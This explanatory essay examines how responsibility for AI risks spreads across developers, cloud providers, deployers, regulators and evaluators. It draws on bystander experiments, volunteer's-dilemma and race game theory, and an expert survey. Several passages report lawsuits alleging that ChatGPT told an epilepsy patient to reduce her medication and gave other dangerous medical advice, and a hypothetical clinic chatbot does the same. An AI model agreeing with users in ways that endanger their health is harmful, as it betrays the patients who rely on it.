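# Diffusion of responsibility and low trust among AI developers, regulators and the public

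## What do diffuse responsibility and low trust mean?

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each party's duty to act, or of its sense of that duty, because others could act instead. It is best known from psychology experiments on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency, but it can affect organisations too. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a likely case because a single product usually involves one company that trained the underlying model, another that supplied the computers, a third that sells the product, and several governments with some authority over all of them. Each could reduce the risk that the product does harm, but each can say that the others should do so.

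Low trust is a separate condition that often appears in the same disputes. Trust is the willingness to rely on a party one cannot fully check, and hardly anyone outside an AI company can fully check what happens inside it.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 risks. These range from fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy to the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. No single organisation could manage all of these risks.

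### The parties and what each can do

Saeri and colleagues divide the parties into seven kinds, with definitions they adapted from American and Australian government standards. They separate developers of general-purpose systems from developers of specialised ones, and they have no separate category for outside evaluators, who matter a good deal to any question about trust. The list below merges the two kinds of developer and adds the evaluators.

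- Developers train AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. They can test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse certain requests, protect it from theft, or decide not to release it.
- Cloud and chip providers sell the computing power that a model needs, and can turn a customer away or cut one off.
- Deployers put a model, often someone else's, to use with customers, staff or citizens. They choose the setting, so they can keep the model away from tasks it does badly and have a person check its work.
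- Legislators write binding rules, and regulators enforce them with inspections, orders and fines.
- Outside evaluators test models and check what companies claim about them. They can report a problem but can seldom order anyone to fix it.
- Users can check an answer before acting on it, report a fault, or stop using the system.
- People affected by AI without using it, such as a job applicant whom a screening program turns down, can complain, sue, campaign and vote.

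One organisation can have several of these roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is both a developer and a deployer because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who calls a developer responsible for a harm is making at least one of four claims. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them, and *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies his scheme to AI in systems where failure can injure people. An actor is causally responsible if something it did or failed to do helped cause the harm. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame. It is legally responsible, or liable, if it must pay compensation or accept a penalty. It has role responsibility if preventing the harm was its job. These kinds of responsibility overlap, but an actor can have one without another. People generally don't deserve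 blame for harm they had no part in causing, but they can cause harm without deserving blame, and the law sometimes makes one party pay for what another did.

Suppose a chain of clinics offers its patients a chatbot. A software firm built it on a model licensed from a large developer, and an independent assessor had a contract to check its medical answers before launch. A patient with epilepsy asks the chatbot whether she can halve her dose. It replies that this sounds reasonable, and she has a seizure.

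The developer caused the bad answer, in the sense that its training left the model too ready to agree with people. But the developer had warned its customers against medical use, and most people would blame the software firm, whose managers had seen similar answers in their own tests and launched anyway. The patient sues the clinics, and a court may well make them pay, since they offered her the service under their own name. The assessor was supposed to catch the fault but missed it because the software firm held back the worst test results. All four can say, with some truth, that somebody else was responsible. Some of the blame would shift if a detail were different, for example if the developer had given no warning.

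Real disputes are less clear-cut. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. On October 27 her parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide the plan from her doctors. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the case involved an older version of the product, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* Nobody has proved the allegations in court. Proving that ChatGPT caused her death would not settle the matter either, because a harmful outcome alone does not establish legal responsibility, as National Law Review noted in *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk*.

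A Florida pastor, Scott Winters, had sued OpenAI in July over advice about his dizziness. His suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The accusation implies that a company whose product gives medical advice has taken on a doctor's role and the duties that go with it.

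Surveys tend to combine these meanings. Saeri and colleagues told the experts they surveyed that responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, and they concede that a single rating cannot separate who should act from who could. The power to prevent a harm is separate from all four senses above. A cloud provider may be able to stop a harm that it did not cause, has no duty to prevent and will never have to pay for.

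### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for the result. The usual responses are to blame the most senior official or everyone together. Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means, and preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

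Nearly four decades later, Thompson examined the excuses that challenge this approach in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The most familiar is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson replies, following Hart and the jurist Tony Honoré, that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. A developer that defends a risky release by saying a rival would have released something similar is making the same excuse, and the same reply applies. The developer may still be right about the rival, so competition remains a practical problem even where it fails as a moral defence.

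Thompson argues that failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. But he admits that this way of assigning responsibility has limits, because the damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse exceeds the sum of every individual's share of the blame.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem in computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, finds that all four remain in machine learning.

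The problem of many hands has become worse. One group decides what a model should learn, and others collect the data, train several versions, choose one and monitor it in use. Many firms also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many people.

The next barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs", a natural hazard of software that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because its systems are statistical and some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that tests at 94 percent accuracy. Its makers can attribute each missed cancer to the expected 6 percent error rate. If performance drops well below what they promised, they can call that a bug too, even though their own negligence may have caused it.

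Nissenbaum's other two barriers are the computer as scapegoat and ownership without liability. In the first, people blame the machine, which she compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In the second, software companies keep their rights over a product but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in terms of service that customers accept without reading. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, illustrates all four barriers with a standard teaching case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. It notes that the American regulator afterwards changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

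Cooper and colleagues regard one of these barriers, the difficulty of tracing a harm back through borrowed components, as a technical problem that people can solve. Ryan and colleagues add that engineers who build aircraft or medical devices already have to show, with evidence, how they reduced the faults in their software, so "bugs happen" is not a sufficient excuse in those fields. They also describe how the human operator nearest to an accident can become a "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for outputs that he or she did not produce and may not understand. Involving many people can therefore leave one person with far too much responsibility. This differs from the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers see, where nobody can fairly answer for a machine.

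### A checklist for accountability

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) narrows the term to a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The paper is about the European Union, but its definition applies elsewhere too, and any arrangement can be checked against each of these conditions.

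| Question | The clinics, when the injured patient sues | A developer that publishes safety tests by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The clinic chain | The developer |
| For what? | The patient's seizure | Whatever it chose to test and report |
| To whom? | A court that can question witnesses and rule | Anyone who happens to read the report |
| With what consequences? | Damages | Possibly some bad press |

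Bovens considers transparency very important to accountability, because a forum needs information, but not sufficient, because publishing something does not oblige the publisher to answer anyone in particular. He is firmest that consequences must be possible. A forum need not punish anyone, but if it could not, the actor would only be handing out information.

He accepts various kinds of consequences, including a ruined reputation and a penalty from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Outside evaluators of AI mostly depend on this second kind, since they can find a fault but need a regulator, a customer or a newspaper to impose consequences for it.

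The party held accountable need not be the party at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may choose to hold someone accountable because they can pay or because they can explain what happened. Both reasons apply to the clinics in the example.

### Shared and diffuse responsibility

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done. But whether anyone does the work at all depends on how the parties divide it beforehand.

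In an operating theatre, the surgeon cuts, the anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and a nurse counts the sponges before the surgeon closes the wound. All of them protect the patient, but if a sponge goes missing, everyone knows whose count was wrong. A committee in which any member may raise an alarm but nobody has to may be larger and cleverer than the surgical team, but when it misses a danger, the only available answer to "who failed?" is "all of us". Thompson says of that answer, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it."

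The surgical team has shared responsibility, in which several parties each hold a stated part of a task, while the committee has diffuse responsibility. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe two possible results of spreading responsibility for AI over many parties. It can give defence in depth, where one layer of safeguards catches what another misses, or it can produce an "accountability sink", where a task that is everyone's responsibility ends up being no one's.

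The number of parties does not decide which of the two results. Thompson notes with some irony that his remedy for the problem of many hands is to create more hands, with more precisely defined responsibilities. He wants designated overseers to watch how an organisation works and press for changes, so that people know in advance whom to blame if the watching stops. These overseers should be independent of the organisation and know it well, but the two demands conflict because the best knowledge comes from friends on the inside. Anyone who evaluates an AI company from close up has the same difficulty.

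A division of labour can fail in other ways too. Ryan and colleagues look for faults such as a duty that nobody holds, a duty that two parties hold, and a duty that its holder was never told about. The assessor in the chatbot example had a different problem. It formally had the task but had no power to make the software firm hand over its test results. A governance gap exists when no party is bound to do a task needed to manage a risk, or when no one can enforce that task. The assessor's contract left a gap of the second kind.

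### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whether the other party deserves it. In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The paper proposes three grounds for trust.

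Ability is competence in the matter at hand, so writing excellent software does not show that a company can judge the risk of a biological weapon. Goodwill, which Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, is the belief that the other party wants to do you good for reasons beyond its own profit. Integrity is the belief that the other party holds to principles you accept. A firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense, unless you accept that principle.

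The three can vary independently, so a claim that the public distrusts AI companies, or that companies distrust regulators, is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three is lacking. A citizen may think a developer is highly capable but indifferent to her interests. The developer may think its regulator is well-meaning but not skilled enough for the job. The regulator could not resolve that complaint by being more open about its motives.

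Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual trusting another inside an organisation, so applying it to a public trusting an industry is an extrapolation. Their three grounds for trust are also perceptions, and someone may see ability and integrity where there is neither. Low trust is therefore not in itself a fault to correct, and it is accurate when a company has earned it.

People can also cooperate without trust. They cooperate with coworkers they distrust if a manager will punish any betrayal, and Mayer and colleagues count that as cooperation under control, because the risk is gone. Two rival developers under a strict inspector could cooperate in the same way. Low trust therefore does the most damage where accountability is weakest, because the parties have nothing else to rely on.

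Both trust and distrust can leave work undone. A regulator that trusts developers may inspect less, and a developer that counts on the regulator to catch what it misses may test less. Distrust can stall work if companies withhold information from officials they expect to misuse it, though it can also lead a legislature to write a law that a more trusting one would have skipped. Some work goes undone for reasons that have little to do with waiting for others. A company may sincerely disagree that a risk is large enough to address, or may fear losing the market to competitors if it acts alone. Clearer roles would solve neither problem. Those cases aside, the question is whether the parties leave work undone because they rely on each other or because they distrust each other.

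## Why would several able parties each leave the work to another?

The best-known research on why people leave urgent work to others followed the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in a residential part of New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Preachers and commentators blamed moral decay. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason, and designed an experiment to test this. Later researchers have questioned the newspaper's account, but the experiment does not depend on it.

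### The seizure experiment

Students at New York University came for what they thought was a discussion of college life. Each sat alone in a small room and talked to what seemed to be other students over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. The experimenter promised not to listen. The other voices were all recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet.

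The student could stay seated or go to find an assistant at the end of the corridor, but had no way to learn what the other listeners were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed could hear the seizure. Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent left to report it before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. The share was 62 percent among the 26 who believed one other person was listening, and 31 percent among the 13 who believed there were four others.

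The average delay also rose, from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Everyone who thought she was alone eventually reported the seizure. Of those who thought they had four companions, 38 percent were still in their rooms when the experimenter ended the session after six minutes.

Darley and Latané thought that witnesses to an emergency feel less pressure to act when others are present. A lone witness knows that any help must come from her, but one of several witnesses shares the duty to help and the blame if nobody does. If she can't see the others, she can also assume that one of them has already gone for help and that a second report would be pointless.

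The students who stayed put seemed worried rather than callous. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the young man was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still undecided about helping, afraid of leaving him to suffer but also of making fools of themselves or ruining the experiment. Personality tests did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the figures show otherwise.

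### How general the effect is

The three groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students, but many other researchers have repeated the finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled research from the 1960s to 2010 with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

A passive companion discouraged people from helping much less when the situation looked dangerous. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, participants watched a man turn aggressive towards a woman. Some sat alone, and others sat beside a supposed fellow participant who shrugged and did not want to get involved. When the aggressor was small and skinny, 50 percent of those sitting alone went to help, against 6 percent of those with a companion. When he was large and brutish, the figures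 were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. Few risks from AI are as obvious as a large man getting violent, so the small, skinny aggressor may be the closer comparison.

Relationships between bystanders also matter. *The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Crowther, 2008) found that a larger group made strangers less likely to step in, but friends more likely, in a street-violence scenario.

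The evidence is mixed on whether people are less likely to act when someone more expert is present. Darley and Latané told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure. But *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they recognised someone competent among the bystanders. A hospital that buys an AI system from a famous developer might similarly skip tests that it would have run on an unknown firm's product.

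### One person's chance and the group's chance

A person in trouble needs help from at least one bystander, no matter which. Darley and Latané gave a formula for the chance of getting it. If each of n bystanders acts with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. The last column of this table applies the formula to their results.

| Other listeners the student believed in | Share of students who reported in time | Chance that at least one listener in such a group would report |
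|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

If five listeners each act 31 percent of the time, the chance that all five fail to act is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 percent. The victim is therefore about as likely to get help from five such listeners as from a lone one, but he has to wait longer. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had gone for help about half the time, while Darley and Latané calculated that nobody in a group of five would have gone.

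Help seems more likely on real streets. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9 percent of them, and the odds of this rose by about 10 percent with each additional bystander. Most bystanders did not step in, though. On average, 16 were present and fewer than four did anything the researchers counted as help.

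These recordings come from city centres full of bars and restaurants, and Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as help. They did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a bigger crowd, so their result does not refute the laboratory effect. A crowd can make each member less willing to help and still contain enough willing people.

Extra bystanders seem to help a victim less when the bystanders can see one another. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reanalysed a 1981 review of the early experiments. In studies where bystanders knew about each other but could not see or talk to each other, the estimated chance that a victim would get help rose from 80 percent with one bystander to 87 percent with two and 93 percent with five. In studies that put real groups of people in full view of each other, the chance was 61 percent with one bystander,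 51 percent with two and 58 percent with five, so the extra people did not improve it. Stalder admits that the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, but a plausible reason for the gap is that people who see others doing nothing may copy them or decide that nothing is wrong. AI developers watch each other closely, and one that sees its rivals release similar models without alarm may take their calm as evidence that the models are safe.

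Someone may also step in and fail to help. In *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, Levine (2025) reviews the research based on camera footage and concludes that in serious emergencies the main difficulty is making an intervention work, which depends on the group being present and coordinated. Similarly, an outside evaluator's warning about a model fails if nobody acts on it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

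Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show why even calm, calculating parties might leave work undone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the basic case in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and connected it with Darley and Latané's psychological findings.

Each of n parties can act, at a cost of c, or stay out. If at least one party acts, every party gains b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, they gain nothing. For example, several companies might build products on the same free AI model and suspect that it has a hidden flaw. Any one of them could pay for a thorough test and publish the result, which would benefit them all.

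Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It should pay for the test if it expects nobody else to, since b − c is better than nothing, and otherwise save its money. The game has n stable outcomes in which exactly one company pays, but each company prefers those in which another does. If the companies are alike and have no way to settle who should run the test, the only stable outcome that treats them equally is one in which each runs it with the same probability.

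To find that probability, let q be the chance that any one company stays out. A company that acts gets b − c for certain. A company that stays out gets b unless all n − 1 others stay out too, so it can expect b × (1 − q^(n−1)). It will leave its choice to chance only if these two amounts are equal:

b − c = b − b × q^(n−1)

The two b's cancel, leaving q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). Here are the results when c is a quarter of b.

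| Number of parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

When the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25 percent as the group grows. Adding parties helps no one, because each can expect only the benefit minus the burden, which is what it would have had by doing the work itself. The size of the burden matters more than the size of the group. Among ten parties, the chance that nobody acts is about 0.6 percent if the burden is one hundredth of the benefit and 46 percent if it is half.

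In the laboratory experiments reported in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, while the theory predicts they should become more common. Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random variation to people's choices, which makes it likely that someone in a large group will volunteer.

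Some of those volunteers may like being the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Anyone with the bonus could give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would get nearly the same bonus. Between 15 and 36 percent, depending on the cost and on whether donors would get public credit, offered to pay immediately rather than wait to see whether somebody else would. Even at 15 percent, a random group of ten has an 80 percent chance of containing at least one such person. Bergstrom and colleagues think these eager volunteers explain how Wikipedia and blood banks survive, but that a few of them are not enough when a task needs wide participation.

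The prediction depends on the rules. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) showed that when parties can watch one another, each has to decide how long to wait before doing the work itself. According to *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), a larger group can be more likely to get the job done if volunteers make it easier for each other. Naming one party in advance removes the problem if that party is able and willing to do the work.

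### Restraint and the limits of trust

One volunteer is enough to test a shared component, but often not enough to avoid a danger that any of several parties could create. If a developer holds back a risky model and a rival releases a similar one, the public faces much the same risk and the cautious developer loses customers. So besides waiting for others to do the work, a party may be willing to act but afraid to do so alone.

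Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. This table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In an assurance game, each party prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a developer if its rival also restrains itself and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains itself and 2 if both race. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore better when p exceeds 2/3. A developer that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of restraint will race, even though both would prefer joint restraint. If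 each could raise the other's confidence to 70 percent, perhaps by letting inspectors in, both would choose restraint without any penalty.

Reducing the harm from betrayal also helps. If a developer received a payoff of 1 instead of 0 when it alone showed restraint, perhaps because customers rewarded its caution, the confidence it needed in others' restraint would fall from two thirds to one half.

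If the 3 becomes a 5, racing against a cautious rival brings in more than joint restraint does. The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is greater than the 4p from restraint for every value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More trust doesn't help, because even a developer certain of its rival's restraint will race to get 5 instead of 4. Both developers end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

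A fine can make restraint the better choice. If an enforcer fines any racer an amount f, a developer does better to hold back when p, the probability it gives to its rival holding back, is greater than 2 − f. A fine below 1 is too small to make restraint the better choice at any level of trust. A fine of 1.5 creates an assurance game, in which restraint is better if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, so trust matters again. With a fine above 2, restraint is better even for a developer that expects its rival to cheat. This assumes that the enforcer catches every racer.

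### Which game the AI race resembles

Advocates of racing often treat the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. They argue that racing raises several risks, may bring a smaller prize than advocates expect, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, the 5 in the table is too high.

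Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find where the boundary lies. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would be ruinous for both. The outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning safely.

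In the model, when two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each state races whatever the other does if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds the states are in an assurance game, and the result depends on trust. When the states are not evenly matched, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

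The thresholds are only as reliable as their inputs, and nobody can measure how many times worse a loss of control would be than victory. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the model undermines the claim that racing must be in a state's interest no matter how great the danger is.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which was prompted by that year's calls from AI leaders to slow down. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, the greater the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they pace themselves out of self-interest,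 and the leader stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern is stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its latest AI models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so cheating is more attractive. The model's assumption that safety knowledge advances whatever the firms do limits what it can show about neglected work, though, because nobody has to volunteer to produce that knowledge.

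To study how people behave in such races, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved her a step and a half and paid her more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised her risk of a setback if she won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

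People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, as the researchers had predicted they would. A participant's general appetite for risk did not predict her choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice, and people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than those ahead, but this pattern was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

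Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as fear of falling behind. They found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The risk in their game also fell only on the player who took it, while a disaster in the real race could harm everybody. It is also impossible to tell from the choices alone whether players were afraid or simply imitating or retaliating.

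### Where the models misfit

Nobody has shown that an organisation hesitates for the same reasons as Darley and Latané's students, each nervous and alone in a room. The students were bystanders to a seizure they had not caused, but a developer whose product hurts someone built that product and earned money from it. The seizure was over in minutes and the students could not talk to each other, while companies and governments have years and can negotiate, hire experts and sign contracts.

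The simple volunteer's dilemma also treats all parties as equals. But among those involved with AI, only governments can compel the others, and developers usually know far more than anyone else about what their models do. A company collects the revenue from an early release, while much of the risk may fall on people who have never bought anything from it.

These differences can make the formula misleading. Suppose a test would cost a developer a tenth of what it would gain from having the test done, and a regulator half of what it would gain. In the version of the game where both act at random, each must act just often enough that the other does equally well by acting or waiting. The regulator therefore acts 90 percent of the time and the developer only 50 percent, so the party with the higher cost relative to its gain is more likely to run the test. It would be rash to expect a real regulator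 and company to behave this way. The percentages in the earlier table show how waiting can arise among equals, but they are not forecasts about AI.

Responsibility can also spread out within a single organisation. Engineers at a company may expect the safety team to object to a launch, while the safety team expects the executives to do so. Roussel and colleagues concede that states, too, are made up of many people with their own contests to win, and that a governing party facing an election may put winning it ahead of a sensible long-term policy.

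### Signs of deferral, fear and disagreement

A party that does nothing may be deferring (waiting for another to do the work), afraid to act alone, or unconvinced that the work is needed, and these look much the same from outside. Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment suggests distinguishing deferral from the other reasons by watching what people do when nobody else can help. Some people refused to pay even in rounds where only they could, so they were not relying on anyone else. About a fifth refused when paying cost $1, and about 40 percent did when it cost $4.

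The researchers estimated that a further 15 to 38 percent would help only as a last resort. At the higher price, outright refusal was clearly more common than deferral. So if several companies neglect an expensive safety measure, they are not necessarily each waiting for the others. The defibrillator study is consistent with this. A crowd made people less willing to run for help or fetch the device, but few were willing to use it whether or not there was a crowd.

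The table extends this kind of test to the other two explanations, using the logic of the games above.

| What to look for | Deferral | Fear of acting alone | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party learns that nobody else is doing the task | It starts to do it | It still holds back | It still holds back |
| Rivals accept a limit that outsiders can check | It changes little, unless the deal also gives it the task | It accepts the limit too | It resists, or does the minimum |
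| The task would not put it behind its rivals | It may still leave the task to others | It does the task | It skips the task as unnecessary |
| New evidence shows that the danger is greater | It urges someone else to act | It asks for a rule that binds everyone | It begins to act |
| Internal papers on why it held back | They name another party as the one in charge | They discuss a competitor's plans | They rate the risk as small |

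These signs are imperfect. A company can have more than one reason for leaving the work to others, and its departments can have different reasons. A party may also accept that a danger is real, have no rival to fear, and still refuse to pay to reduce it. It would look like a party that doubts the danger until someone read its internal papers. A regulator without staff or legal authority may be unable to act even after it learns that the task is its own.

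Leaving the work to another party can be reasonable. A small firm that relies on a developer's safety tests is using its money sensibly if the developer has run them. Problems arise when neither has checked what the other is doing.

Public statements are the weakest evidence of why a party fails to act. Darley and Latané's students sincerely but wrongly believed that the other listeners had not affected them, and a company also has lawyers and shareholders to consider. A developer risks little by saying that it would slow down if its rivals did. If the rivals then offer terms that an outside inspector can verify and the developer turns them down, fear of being left behind was probably not its main reason for refusing to slow down. If it signs and then cheats, it was in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement needed a penalty.

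## Who do experts and the public think should manage AI risks?

A party can leave a task to others only if it thinks they are responsible for it or might do it anyway. So it matters whom people expect to manage AI risks, and whether those parties accept that responsibility.

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to ask their 272 experts who should manage AI risks. In this method, specialists answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see how the others voted and read their anonymous reasons. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of these experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

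For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Each score covered obligation, capability and causal influence together.

Developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. People affected by AI without using it mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought that they and the users were the most vulnerable to harm.

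The experts mostly rated suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data low on both responsibility and vulnerability, but thought them more vulnerable to four of the risks: environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, security weaknesses in AI systems, and AI with dangerous capabilities. In *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of large companies, the suppliers' average responsibility score was 4.8 for environmental harm, 4.4 for security weaknesses in AI systems, and below 4 for the other risks. Some experts wanted a higher responsibility score because a cloud provider decides which models to offer and how much a check for bias costs. Another couldn't see how to hold a provider responsible for its customers' conduct without giving up the customers' privacy.

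### The moral hazard argument

Economists call it moral hazard when a party that controls a risk doesn't bear all the losses it can cause, as when a driver with generous insurance parks carelessly. Saeri and colleagues think AI fits this description. A developer loses business by delaying a release, while users and the public suffer most of the harm from a hasty one.

The same split exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are the most exposed and engineers, manufacturers and regulators do most of the prevention. But binding standards and the threat of lawsuits give those parties reasons to be careful, and Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent". They also worry that the two most responsible parties could both become less effective at managing risk, because competitive pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

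The experts put developers' own vulnerability at 3 or 4 out of 5, mainly because of lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. One expert added that employees of each AI company are also at risk from the recklessness of all the others. The moral hazard is therefore partial, and it is worst for disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, the number of risks above 10 percent fell to five. These estimates are opinions and are probably on the high side, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be keener to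 join such a panel. Still, the experts expected ordinary precautions to reduce every risk.

### Can two parties both be primarily responsible?

The experts chose two actors as "primarily responsible", though the phrase ought to describe only one. They could do so because they scored each actor separately, and an expert who thought that everyone should do more could give everyone a 5. In contrast, to estimate how bad a harm would be, they had to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, so giving more to catastrophe meant giving less to another level. Deployers scored nearly as high as the top two, averaging between 3.7 and 4.7 on each of the 23 risks that Saeri and colleagues plotted in the follow-up.

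Each of the two top parties is made up of many organizations. The developers of general-purpose AI all have rivals they can point to, and the governance category covers every legislature, regulator and standards body in the world. A legislature can wait for a standards body to define a safe model while the standards body waits for a legislature to make its definitions binding.

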